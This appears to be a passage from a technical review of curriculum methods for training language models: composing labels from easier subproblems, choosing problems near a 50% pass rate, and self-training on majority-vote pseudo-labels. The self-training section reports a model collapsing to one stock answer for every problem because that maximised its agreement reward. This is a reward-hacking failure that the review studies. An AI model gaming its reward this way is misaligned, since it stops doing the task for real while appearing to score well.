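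For comparison, the same starting models labelled the same larger problems directly. The table gives the percentage of correct labels at each round's new difficulty level, from first round to last. For addition and longest runs, it counts only the composed labels that passed a filter.

| Task | Seed data | Increase per round | Rounds | Composed labels | Direct labels |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
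| Grid navigation | 1 room | 1 room | 12 | 99.1 to 93.8 | 0 throughout |
| Addition | 3 to 7 digits | 2 digits | 8 | Above 96 throughout | 0 throughout |
| Longest run | 6 to 10 symbols | 9 symbols, after a first increase of 10 | 8 | Above 96 throughout | 87.1 to 54.9 |
| Bash pipelines | Single commands | 1 command | 3 | 90.6 to 80.6 | 7.9 to 0.5 |

In grid navigation, adding one room is the smallest possible increase in difficulty, yet every direct label was wrong from the first round. The model had trained only on single rooms, without corridors. In Bash, the starting model answered about 70% of multi-step instructions with a single command. After three rounds with composed labels, it solved 83% to 94% of pipelines at each length from two to six commands, although it had trained on no more than four. With direct labels, it never solved more than 11%.

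Direct labels did help on the longest-run task, where most of them were correct at the start. They raised average accuracy on strings of 11 to 83 symbols from 59.8% to 75.9%, compared with 97.6% for composed labels.

Accurate labels did not ensure that the model learned the larger problems. In the last grid round, 93.8% of the labels for 13-room grids were correct, but the trained model solved only 47.0% of 13-room test grids.

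Composed labels might also allow much larger steps in difficulty. The starting model could already find a correct route through 76.5% of the 13-room test grids by solving one room at a time, so a single jump from one room to 13 could have begun with mostly correct labels. Every grid run added one room per round, so it is unclear whether the model could have learned from such a jump.

The size of the parts matters too. In the second and third Bash rounds, the first part was a pipeline of several commands, which the model had only recently learned to write. By the third round, 80.6% of the labels for four-command pipelines were correct. The starting model, working one command at a time, got 92.9% of six-command test pipelines right. The training and test pipelines differed, but building from single commands would probably have given better labels.

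### Weak starting models

Suppose each problem has ten parts and the model solves each part with 90% accuracy. If the errors are independent, about 35% of the composed labels will be correct. That share can be as high as 90% if the errors all fall on the same problems, or as low as zero if the model gets each part wrong on a different tenth of them. These figures assume that the rule for combining the parts is valid and that any wrong part makes the whole label wrong.

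Shin and colleagues ran the 12-round grid schedule from starting models of different strengths. The table gives the percentage of correct composed labels.

| Starting accuracy on one room | Labels for 2 rooms | Labels for 13 rooms |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 58.3 | 31.7 | 6.3 |
| 79.9 | 61.9 | 22.9 |
| 90.4 | 82.5 | 51.5 |
| 95.0 | 89.7 | 67.8 |
| 99.4 | 98.8 | 95.3 |

The model that began at 79.9%, after 3,000 updates on single rooms, ended with an average accuracy of 19.4% on grids of two to 13 rooms. The one that began at 99.4%, after 30,000 updates, ended at 80.9%. The extra 27,000 updates equal the number in three later rounds, so training longer before the first increase in difficulty was well worth it.

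### Joining rules that sometimes fail

Without the carry filter, 38.0% of the addition labels were correct in the first round and only 3.2% in the last. Longer sums have more boundaries between blocks where a carry can cross. If each boundary has a 38% chance of avoiding a carry, a sum with four boundaries avoids carries at all four only about 2% of the time. At a pass rate of 3.2%, a trainer who joins blocks at random would need to make about 30 sums for each one that passes the filter.

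The filter raised final accuracy on sums of eight to 23 digits from 33.5% to 93.7%. It removed every training sum with a carry between its own blocks, but the model still learned to solve many such sums. The remaining training data included carries within blocks, and the model probably learned to apply the same operation at other positions.

A trainer could skip the extra training and split each problem when the model is in use. On the same addition test, the starting model got 23.2% right this way, because the joining rule failed on most sums. Where the rule always worked, splitting did better than training. It scored 88.6% on grids of two to 13 rooms and 94.9% on Bash pipelines, while the trained model scored 80.9% and 88.1%. But splitting requires a correct split for every new problem and a separate answer for each part.

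### Answers that no combination produces

Joining the strings 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s. The longest runs in the two parts have lengths four and two, so the rule takes the larger and gives four, which is wrong. A filter can remove such cases by checking whether the digits on either side of the join match, but then none of the remaining problems contains a run longer than the longest one in its parts.

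The trained model averaged 97.6% accuracy but did badly on such runs. With or without the filter, accuracy was close to zero when a run crossed the join and was three symbols longer than any run in either part. Long runs are rare in random strings, so these failures barely affected the average.

An earlier abstract by Shin and colleagues reported that models could still generalize to the cases their filters removed. Their later experiments support this for carries but not for long runs. The addition model could learn about carries from sums within each block, but the longest-run model had no labels with the longer answers it needed.

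Coverage also mattered in Bash. All 119 commands appeared in training as single-command problems, but Shin and colleagues left 30 of them out of the training pipelines. Accuracy was 88% on test pipelines with none of those 30 commands, 73% on those with one, and 46% on those made up entirely of them. A round that adds longer problems therefore also needs to include a wide variety of parts in them.

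### Comparison with one-digit steps

Unfiltered direct labels worked in Lee and colleagues' reverse addition experiments, which used one-digit steps, but failed completely in Shin and colleagues' experiments, which used two-digit steps. Lee and colleagues also had an easier digit order, a wider seed range and 2 million seed examples, compared with 250,000 for Shin and colleagues.

Shin and colleagues tested smaller steps. They retrained two starting models until both were accurate on eight-digit sums, then increased the length one digit at a time, using direct labels and Lee and colleagues' length filter. The models learned nine-digit sums in the first round but nothing longer in 16 rounds. From ten digits on, most labels were wrong despite the filter.

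With composed labels and two-digit steps, the same starting models reached at least 97% accuracy at every length up to 23 digits, in eight rounds and about half the computing time. Halving the step size was therefore not enough to make direct labels work. Lee and colleagues did succeed with ordinary digit order and the same kind of filter, but their seed data went up to ten digits. The wider seed range or the larger training set may explain their success.

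### Questions that require several facts

Shin and colleagues also used MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts. For example, to find when the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died, the model first identifies King George III and then finds that he died in 1820. MuSiQue provides the split into steps for each question, along with passages to search.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, 65.2% of composed labels and 53.2% of direct labels were correct on two-fact questions in the first round. On four-fact questions in the third round, the figures were 70.5% and 46.1%. Composed labels did not become less accurate as the number of facts grew, partly because the model saw the original question and passages again at the last step, along with its earlier answers, and could recover from earlier mistakes.

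Most of the errors in the first round came at the last step. After three rounds, average accuracy was 17.1 points higher with composed labels than with direct labels for the 9-billion-parameter model, and 15.5 points higher for a 2-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on four-fact questions rose even while the models were training only on two- or three-fact questions.

### The link to iterated amplification

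Iterated amplification also trains a model on answers assembled from its own answers to easier questions. In one task, Christiano and colleagues asked where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. To find its position after 20 shuffles, their program has the model find where it lands after ten, and then where an item starting there lands after ten more. Each extra level of splitting roughly doubles the number of shuffles, so five levels cover two to 63 shuffles. The assembled answers at each level were slightly less accurate than the model's own answers one level below, because each depended on several answers being correct.

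They also increased the problem size gradually, from 8 to 64, moving up whenever the model reproduced at least 85% of its training labels. This rule can be applied without knowing the correct answers, but a model that has learned to copy wrong labels would also meet the threshold. Accuracy dropped after each increase. The models needed a gradual schedule to learn in a reasonable time even when all labels were correct, so composing labels does not remove the need to choose a step size.

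### A warm start for reinforcement learning

Shin and colleagues also tested whether a short period of training on composed labels could get a model to produce its first correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then reward. The starting model had learned to apply one or two operations to a string of letters, and the target problems required five.

With reinforcement learning alone, the model never produced a correct answer, even after generating 80 million tokens (here, single characters). Training on composed labels, 77.0% of which were correct, raised accuracy from zero to 11.5% in 24 updates. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 19.2% within 40 million tokens, still far below the 77.3% the starting model achieved when given the operations one at a time.

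The starting model already solved 3.3% of Python problems that combined three functions. The warm start and reinforcement learning together raised this to 55.6%. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 54.3% but generated twice as many tokens, so the warm start mainly saved computation in this case.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, also found that their model needed some combined examples before reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. Accuracy improved substantially if the earlier training included two-problem chains, but not at all if it included only separate problems. They note that an earlier study did find that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had. *Compositional Reasoning in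 Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on separate skills may not be enough, and that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills too.

A trainer can also lengthen the chains in small steps. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) linked grade-school mathematics problems so that each answer became an input to the next problem. All the answers were known, so every label was correct. The paper's 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of single problems but only 35.1% of two-problem chains. If its errors had been independent, it would have been expected to solve 68.5% of them. Keeping track of earlier answers was evidently a separate difficulty. A program that joins the parts to make a label does some of this tracking for the model.

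Motwani and colleagues trained the model on single problems first, then added one problem to the chain at each stage. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on four-problem chains from 6.7% to 15.6%, which gave the next stage more correct attempts to learn from. Training only on five-problem chains, or on an even mixture of all five lengths, did not improve results on long chains. *Composition-RL* (2026) likewise reports larger gains when the number of joined problems rises gradually. Motwani and colleagues did not compare one-problem steps with two-problem steps, so their results support raising difficulty gradually but don't show how small each step must be.

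## Choosing problems at the edge of ability when answers are checked

Motwani and colleagues set their sequence of chain lengths before training began. A trainer can instead use the model's recent results to choose the next problems, aiming for the frontier, where the model solves a problem on some attempts but not on others. Several methods do this using known answers or a checker. Because the labels are correct, trials of these methods show how difficulty affects learning, apart from the damage that wrong labels do.

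### Why a 50% pass rate gives the most signal

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If the pass rate is *p*, the average reward is also *p*, and the variance of the rewards is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

This is largest at *p* = 0.5 and falls to zero when the model always succeeds or always fails.

Variance matters because reinforcement learning works by comparing the rewards of different attempts, which is uninformative when the rewards are all equal. The same expression, *p*(1 − *p*), is also the rate at which the pass rate *p* rises with ability in the Rasch model from item response theory. In that model, a small increase in ability therefore adds almost three times as much to a pass rate of 50% as to one of 10%.

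With *n* attempts at a problem, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is 1 − *p*^*n* − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows this chance for eight attempts.

| Pass rate | Variance | Chance of a mixed group | Average size of scaled score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 8% | 0.20 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 57% | 0.60 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 94% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | 1.00 |

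The last column applies to group relative policy optimization, which measures scores in standard deviations. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average size of these scores is 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), assuming enough attempts to measure the pass rate *p* accurately. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the exact pass rate less important. At a pass rate of 10%, the average size is still 60% of its maximum, while the variance is only 36% of its maximum.

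Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) offer a more formal argument in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The paper gives *p*(1 − *p*)/(2λ²) as a lower limit on the divergence between the starting model and the best model under this penalty.

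That limit holds only approximately, when λ is large. The exact distance is

ln(1 − *p* + *p*e^(1/λ)) − *p*/λ

With λ = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, this comes to 4.3, well below the supposed minimum of 12.5. At this λ, the exact distance is largest at a pass rate of about 10%. The distance also measures how far the model could move rather than how fast it learns. The case for aiming at 50% therefore rests mainly on the simpler argument about mixed groups and on experiments.

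### Why another theory recommends 85%

*The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) gives a different target. Its learner makes two-way choices, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. It receives evidence of strength *s* with random noise added, and the learner's precision *k* is 1 divided by the noise's standard deviation. If the noise is normally distributed, accuracy is Φ(*ks*), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *ks*.

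Training raises the learner's precision, *k*. For an example with evidence of strength *s*, a small increase in *k* improves accuracy at a rate of *s* × φ(*ks*), where φ is the height of the normal curve. For any given *k*, this rate is highest when *ks* = 1, which corresponds to 84% accuracy, or an error rate of 15.87%. Learners gain little from examples with strong evidence, which they already get right, or from examples with almost no evidence, where even a much more precise learner would be close to guessing.

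Part of the gap between 50% and 85% comes from the number of possible answers. Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, but a model that solves an open-ended mathematics problem half the time is doing far better than guessing.

The two theories also differ in how they model learning. For Wilson and colleagues, learning multiplies the evidence by a larger *k*, which has no effect when the evidence is zero. In the Rasch model, learning adds to ability, which helps most when success and failure are equally likely. The best accuracy in Wilson and colleagues' model also depends on the type of noise, and drops to 82% and 75% under two distributions that produce more extreme values than the normal one.

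Missing the target accuracy by a little slows learning only slightly. By Wilson and colleagues' formula, training at 75% or 90% accuracy still gives about nine-tenths of the maximum rate of learning. Leaving the difficulty unchanged slows learning far more, because the examples become too easy. Precision then grows only with the square root of the logarithm of training time, whereas at constant accuracy it grows with the square root of training time.

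Wilson and colleagues ran simulations in which a small neural network learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. Its test accuracy peaked when training accuracy was held near 85%, and was about ten points lower at the worst training accuracy they tried. They left open what happens with more than two categories, or when a model trains on examples in batches, as language models do.

### Discarding problems outside a band

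Bae and colleagues aim for 50% by discarding problems that are too easy or too hard. For each update, their method does the following:

1. Take the problems that the model has attempted least often so far.
2. Sample 16 attempts at each one.
3. Keep the problem only if the share of correct attempts falls within a chosen band.
4. Continue until there are 16 problems in the batch.
5. Update the model on those attempts.

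They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems this way. The table gives the model's average score on five mathematics test sets, which was 20.2 before reinforcement learning.

| Problems kept | Average score |
|---|---:|
| All | 26.3 |
| All except those with no correct attempts | 24.9 |
| All except those with no wrong attempts | 24.2 |
| Only those with both | 27.3 |
| Between 10% and 90% correct | 28.4 |
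| Between 20% and 80% correct | 29.8 |
| Between 30% and 70% correct | 30.1 |
| Between 40% and 60% correct | 29.9 |

Filtering problems to the 30% to 70% band raised the score by 3.8 points over no filter. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 2.2 points. The paper's headline gain of 12 points on one contest set is measured against the model before any reinforcement learning. Compared with reinforcement learning without a filter, the gain on that set was 4.8 points.

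Removing only the problems with no correct attempts, or only those with no wrong ones, lowered the score, while removing both kinds raised it. This is odd, because correctness gives no training signal on either kind. Bae and colleagues argue that training needs a balance between attempts it reinforces and attempts it discourages. Chance could also explain part of the pattern, since one of the five test sets appears to have only 30 problems, and a single extra correct answer there raises the average by 0.7 points.

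The band raises difficulty without anyone choosing a step size. The model in training kept an average error rate of about 50% on the selected batches. When Bae and colleagues gave the same batches to the starting model, its error rate rose from early batches to late ones. Selecting problems only once, before training, worked less well. Four versions scored between 26.3 and 28.4, compared with 29.8 for the same 20% to 80% band applied throughout training.

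Training with the narrowest band needed less than half as many updates to overtake unfiltered training, but it took longer overall because the filter threw away so many attempts that it had to sample many more to fill each batch.

### Moving a target difficulty

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, avoid discarding attempts by scoring every problem before training. A separate 7-billion-parameter model attempts each problem 128 times, and the percentage it gets wrong becomes the difficulty score, from 0 to 100. Training starts with a target difficulty *T* of zero and uses the 1,024 problems closest to the target. After each update, the target changes:

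new *T* = *T* + 50 × tanh(2 × (*R* − 0.5))

*R* is the share of correct answers in the batch, and tanh levels off for large inputs, which prevents very large jumps. *T* must also stay within the range of the difficulty scores.

This rule explicitly sets the size of each step. The target difficulty rises by about 10 points if the model gets 60% of a batch right, by 33 if it gets 90% right, and by at most 38, when every answer is right. It falls by about 10 points if the model gets 40% right. Each batch also covers a range of difficulties. If 10,000 problems are spread evenly over the scale, the 1,024 nearest the target span about 10 points.

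Shi and colleagues tested the rule with two models on three training sets, one mostly hard, one mostly easy and one with an even spread of difficulty. Ordinary reinforcement learning needed 27% to 72% more updates to match the accuracy that the adaptive runs reached partway through training. After 100 updates, the adaptive runs were 0.7 to 3.9 points more accurate. Each result comes from a single run.

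These savings don't count the attempts needed to score the problems. Scoring 10,000 problems takes 1.28 million attempts, whereas 100 updates take about 102,000 if the model attempts each problem in a batch once. However, the scores can be reused for other models, and half as many attempts gave nearly the same scores. Difficulty ratings from GPT-4o require no attempts, and they also led to better results than ordinary training, though by a smaller margin.

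Shi and colleagues present the variance argument as an intuition, which they tested by comparing targets of 20%, 50% and 80% correct. The 50% target gave the highest accuracy throughout training. This suggests the 85% rule sets problems that are too easy for reinforcement learning on open-ended mathematics, although the comparison used only one model and one training set. In a separate run, a model made little progress when it was trained only on problems that the scoring model had failed at least 97% of the time.

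### Choosing among groups of problems

A trainer may have only rough categories, such as the five levels of MATH, or several kinds of puzzle with no common scale. Chen and colleagues treat the choice among them as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler has to find the best-paying slot machine by trying several. Each group of problems has a score *Q*, which starts at zero. The method picks groups with probability proportional to e^(*Q*/τ), where a larger τ means trying low-scoring groups more often. After each update, it recalculates the score for each group it used:

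new *Q* = α*r* + (1 − α)*Q*

Here *r* is the average size of the scaled scores for that group, and α sets how quickly old results lose weight. Because *r* is highest near a 50% pass rate, the method moves on to harder groups as the model masters the easier ones.

Chen and colleagues trained models on the three easiest levels of three puzzles and tested them on the next level up. Countdown requires combining given numbers to reach a target, zebra puzzles require using clues to match people or houses with their properties, and ARC-1D requires finding a rule from three examples. The table compares the bandit with random selection by percentage accuracy on the harder level.

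| Puzzle | 3 billion parameters, random | 3 billion, bandit | 7 billion parameters, random | 7 billion, bandit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Countdown | 47.9 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 55.5 |
| Zebra | 28.5 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 35.5 |
| ARC-1D | 31.3 | 38.1 | 43.6 | 41.8 |

The smaller model gained 6 to 7 points on each puzzle, but the larger one gained only on Zebra. On the levels used in training, the bandit changed accuracy by no more than 3 points for either model. Selection may have mattered less for the larger model because it could already solve enough of the hard problems.

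The bandit can also balance different tasks. Chen and colleagues trained the smaller model on all three puzzles together, with one group for each of the nine combinations of puzzle and level. With random selection, the model's performance on hard Countdown problems collapsed midway through training, but the bandit prevented this.

A high *r* means the model's results vary, but the model may not be learning. On yes-or-no questions that the model can only guess, the pass rate stays near 50%, so the bandit would keep choosing them. The band and the moving target would have the same problem. The 85% rule would avoid this, because under that rule 50% accuracy on a two-way choice means the examples are too hard.

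### Training on failures

Under reinforcement learning, a problem that the model always fails gives no signal, but it may be one of the most useful if the trainer can supply the correct answer. In *Teaching by Failure*, Vejendla (2025) applies this idea in a method called counter-example-driven curricula. In each of five rounds, a program generates 50,000 problems, the current model answers them, and a checker finds the wrong answers. The method discards failures that closely resemble existing training examples, adds the rest to the training set with their correct answers, and trains the model on it.

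For addition, the seed data had numbers of up to three digits, and the maximum length of the new sums rose by two digits per round. So a person still chose how fast the length increased, and the model's failures determined which sums it trained on within that range. In the first round, 65% of the failures involved a single carry. In the second, 55% involved several carries, and in the third, the most common failure was an answer of the wrong length.

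Vejendla measured how well accuracy held up on sums longer than those in training, with 1 as the best possible score. Training on failures scored 0.61, compared with 0.15 for a schedule that raised length in fixed stages, 0.09 for adding random new sums, and 0.02 for the seed data alone. The paper claims a thirtyfold improvement over the seed data alone, but that score is so close to zero that the ratio is not very informative. The paper also reports that adding random sums took 3.75 times as many steps as training on failures to reach a score of 0.3, which is hard to reconcile with the final score of 0.09 for random sums.

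### Whether order matters

Adaptive methods affect both which problems a model trains on and when, so trials of fixed schedules come closer to testing order alone. Wilson and colleagues point out that order would not affect the conclusions of a learner that had perfect memory and applied the rules of probability exactly. Neural networks do not learn this way, so experiments are needed to measure how much order matters.

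*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* compares random sampling with four schedules for problem difficulty: one level at a time from easy to hard, one level at a time from hard to easy, a range that starts with easy problems and widens to include harder ones, and a range that narrows towards the hardest problems. Every schedule had the same number of updates. The trials covered supervised training and reinforcement learning, with six models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. No schedule did consistently better than random sampling on problems harder than those in training.

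In one task, the model worked through a chain of statements about who has how much of something. Training covered problems with one to five reasoning steps. On problems with 11 or more steps, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 3% to 27% with random sampling and to 28% with the easy-to-hard order, so the order made almost no difference. These trials compared final accuracy, so they don't show whether a schedule could speed up learning. They also included no adaptive schedules.

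Liu, Magelinski and colleagues (2026), in *Ladders of Thought*, report a clear ranking, with adaptive selection first, followed by easy-to-hard, random and hard-to-easy order. They used supervised training on solutions written by a stronger model, and made easier versions of each problem by replacing some of its facts with a conclusion drawn from them. For example, if Ana has three boxes of four pencils and buys two more, an easier version says that she has 12 pencils and buys two more. Their adaptive method is also a bandit, but it favours groups of problems on which the model's accuracy has recently improved, so it avoids returning to questions that the model can only guess.

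The ranking is based on average accuracy across several sets of arithmetic word problems. On held-out problems from GSM8K, the source of the training questions, random sampling did better than easy-to-hard ordering. The paper's largest gain, 32 points on one test set, is measured against training on the original questions only, so it includes the benefit of adding easier versions and does not measure the effect of order.

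Two of the studies of adaptive methods also included a fixed easy-to-hard schedule, so four trials can be compared.

| Trial | Training | Test problems | Fixed easy-to-hard compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* | Supervised and reinforcement learning | Harder levels of the same tasks | No consistent difference |
| Liu, Magelinski and colleagues | Supervised | Grade-school mathematics | Better on average, worse on GSM8K |
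| Chen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Trained levels, one harder level, and mathematics tests | Worse in 11 of 18 comparisons |
| Shi and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Six mathematics tests | Faster in three of six comparisons |

Hard-to-easy training was clearly worst in *Ladders of Thought* but about as good as the alternatives in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, possibly because their easiest problems differed. Liu, Magelinski and colleagues simplified some questions until the text contained the answer, so their hard-to-easy schedule ended with problems that required no reasoning. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, even the easiest problems required a calculation or a deduction.

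A strict easy-to-hard order has the opposite weakness, because the model stops training on easy problems once it moves on to harder ones. After training in this order, Chen and colleagues' smaller model scored 55.1% on the Countdown levels it had trained on, compared with 85.9% after random sampling. They suggest it spent too long on easy problems and too little time on hard ones. It may also have forgotten the easier levels.

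Order probably matters most when much of the training set is far beyond the starting model, as in Huang, Nickell and colleagues' proof task. The tasks in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* were more accessible. Before training, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved 39% of the hardest training problems about chains of statements. It solved only 4% of the hardest ones on a task that required adding up many quantities, but the random mixture also contained many problems it could solve. After training, it reached 94% on that level with either order.

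Shi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Both of their models learned faster with a fixed easy-to-hard schedule than with random sampling on the mostly hard training set, but more slowly on the mostly easy one.

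## Language models that label a fixed pool of harder problems

Without an answer key or a checker, a language model has to label the harder problems itself. Several groups have tested this by giving a model a fixed pool of unlabelled mathematics or logic problems. The pool contains every difficulty level the model will see, so the size of each step in difficulty depends on which problems the trainer uses first and how quickly the trainer adds the rest.

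### Agreement as the only reward

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with labels the model produced itself. The model attempted each problem 32 times. Its most common answer became the pseudo-label, and every attempt that matched it earned a reward of 1. Training updated the weights after each batch of 16 labelled problems, so the labeller changed with every update instead of once per round.

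They used three training sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 problems from past AIME contests, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems taken mostly from competitions. They tested the model on other contest problems. With each training set, the model's peak accuracy was roughly double its starting accuracy. With MATH and AIME, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers.

With DAPO, accuracy first rose as fast as it did with correct answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, then collapsed. The model ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. A full pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 updates, so accuracy peaked before the model had seen every problem once. On MATH, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 updates.

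### Why agreement rises while accuracy falls

The average reward on a problem equals the share of attempts that give the most common answer. A model can raise that share by learning to solve the problem more reliably, or by repeating an answer that has nothing to do with it. If 30% of attempts at a hard problem give the most common answer, the average reward is 0.3. A model that answers "1" to every problem earns the maximum reward of 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving a single stock answer is therefore an optimal solution under this reward.

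Early in training, rewarding agreement mostly rewards correct work, but on hard problems a common wrong guess can win the vote. Training may reinforce that guess repeatedly, because it can win on many problems while the correct answer changes from one to the next. Once the guess is frequent enough, it can win on easier problems too.

A collapsed model is also unlikely to recover, because once all 32 attempts earn the same reward, nothing pushes the model to change.

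Test accuracy fell just as the training reward jumped and the model's outputs moved sharply away from the starting model's. A trainer can track the reward and the shift in outputs without correct answers and could treat a sudden jump as a warning, although by then accuracy is already falling.

### Easier problems, smaller pools and frozen labels

Shafayat and colleagues suspected that harder data makes the collapse happen sooner, so they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. In one version they chose the problems by the starting model's true pass rate, which requires knowing the correct answers. In the other they used how often the model gave its most common answer, which doesn't require them. Both versions avoided collapse over three passes and reached about the same accuracy as training on all of DAPO with correct answers.

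Three passes through a third of the problems take as many updates as one pass through all of them. These runs therefore continued well past the point where accuracy had peaked on the full set, so shorter training does not explain their stability.

The size of the pool might explain part of the result with the easiest third of DAPO, which has fewer different problems as well as easier ones. In another experiment, the model trained on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME contest and did not collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that it quickly settled on one answer to each problem, after which all its attempts agreed and learning stopped. With a steady supply of new problems, training keeps rewarding any habit that produces agreement. Training on a random third of DAPO would help separate the effects of pool size and difficulty.

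The easiest-third runs never moved on to the harder problems, so they are evidence about how hard a training set should be but not about how fast difficulty should rise.

Freezing the labels also kept training stable. The starting model labelled the problems once by majority vote, and training used those labels throughout. The results were comparable to those with constantly updated labels. Some frozen labels were surely wrong, but they could not shift towards a stock answer as the model changed.

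Training in rounds is a compromise between frozen and constantly updated labels, because the labels stay fixed within each round. With smaller steps, the labels change more often.

A trainer who has correct answers to a few problems can also use them to stop before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and performance on those problems peaked close to when it peaked on the other test sets.

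### Three rounds from labelled easy problems

Yu and colleagues' method, EasyRL, first trains the model on the 2,000 easy labelled problems, then applies the agreement filter described earlier to the 18,000 harder ones. In each round, the model attempts every remaining problem twice. By default, EasyRL labels every problem where the two answers match and 30% of those where they differ.

The method is meant to choose the 30% with the lowest entropy. But two different answers always have the same entropy under the paper's formula, so entropy alone cannot rank these problems.

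The table shows the problems added in each round. Difficulty is on the ten-point AoPS scale.

| Model | Round | Problems added | Average difficulty | Reported label accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | 7,483 | 6.69 | 31.9% |
| | 2 | 4,078 | 6.73 | 24.7% |
| | 3 | 2,284 | 7.03 | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 | 7,844 | 6.58 | 41.1% |
| | 2 | 4,289 | 6.71 | 29.5% |
| | 3 | 1,055 | 7.43 | 14.1% |
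| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 6,637 | 6.80 | 17.7% |
| | 2 | 4,497 | 6.86 | 18.4% |
| | 3 | 2,774 | 6.96 | 13.9% |

Average difficulty rose by far the most in the first round. If the labelled problems were spread evenly over their range of 3.0 to 4.5, their average difficulty was about 3.75, so the first round raised it by about three points. The second round added at most 0.13 points, and the third added 0.1 to 0.7. The filter barely reduced the first increase, since the problems it chose were only slightly easier than the pool's average of 6.93.

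Label quality steadily improved, as Yu and colleagues say, when each new model labeled the whole pool again. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 31.9% to 37.1% and then 38.3%. But the later rounds trained on problems left over from earlier ones, and label accuracy on those mostly fell, because they were the ones on which the models' answers were most uncertain.

The denominator of these accuracy figures is unclear. If it is only the problems added, more than two-thirds of the smallest model's labels were wrong even in the first round. If it is all the problems remaining in the pool, the added labels were about 77%, 64% and 39% accurate over the three rounds.

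Requiring four matching answers instead of two lowered the reported accuracy from 31.9% to 28.2%, which favours the second reading. A stricter filter should not make the chosen labels less accurate, but it would lower the share of the whole pool that is correctly labelled. On either reading, the smallest model's label accuracy fell by about half or more between the first and third rounds.

Test scores rose anyway. The smallest model averaged 35.7% on five mathematics test sets after training on the labelled problems alone, then 37.1%, 38.6% and 40.3% after the first, second and third rounds. One possible reason is that a wrong label has no effect on training if none of the model's attempts match it. Another is that the correctly labelled easy problems stayed in the training set throughout.

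In a longer run, the model scored 40.4% in the fourth round and 39.5% in the fifth. Yu and colleagues suggest that accumulated label errors may explain the decline, but it comes from two problems in a 40-problem contest set, and accuracy on MATH rose in every round. The 7-billion-parameter model's gain from 46.6% to 50.6% in the third round also depends on a few problems, because six more correct answers on two small contest sets account for 3.7 of the four points.

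### Larger and smaller rounds

Yu and colleagues also tried a single round on the 70% of pseudo-labelled problems with the lowest entropy. On average across the five mathematics sets and the added science questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 34.7% with one round and 36.9% with three. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.6% with one round and 47.2% with three.

The three-round schedule also involved more training. For the smaller model, it covered about 19,800 problems, counting labelled problems each time they were used. If the 70% refers to the whole pool, the single round covered about 14,600. The advantage of three rounds could come from smaller steps, fresher labels or the extra training.

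A more direct test of step size varied the share of disputed problems added in each round. A larger share brings in more uncertain problems sooner. The table gives the smaller model's results after three rounds, with the number of first-round labels calculated from its rate of agreement.

| Share of disputed problems added | Labels in first round | Average on five test sets | Average on the three larger sets |
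|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 4,500 | 38.6 | 42.3 |
| 20% | 6,000 | 40.0 | 44.8 |
| 30% | 7,500 | 40.3 | 44.5 |
| 40% | 9,000 | 37.7 | 44.0 |
| 50% | 10,500 | 37.6 | 43.8 |

On the three larger sets, every share from 20% to 50% gave nearly the same result, so the size of each round mattered little within that range. Adding only 10% did worse. The five-set average is highest at 30%, but most of the drop at 40% comes from two contest sets with only 70 problems between them.

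### From small logic puzzles to larger ones

In the logic puzzles mentioned earlier, difficulty is the number of people the solver must identify as liars or truth-tellers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* reports on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model that judged its own solutions several times each, instead of voting on answers. Solutions it approved often enough became good examples, and those it rejected often enough became bad ones. Training then made the model more likely to produce the good examples than the bad ones.

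The table gives average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people. In the last column, a program judged the solutions correctly.

| Training puzzles | Model's own judgments | Correct judgments |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 2–3 people | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| 2–5 people, mixed | 41.1 | 48.8 |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5 people | 44.8 | 53.3 |

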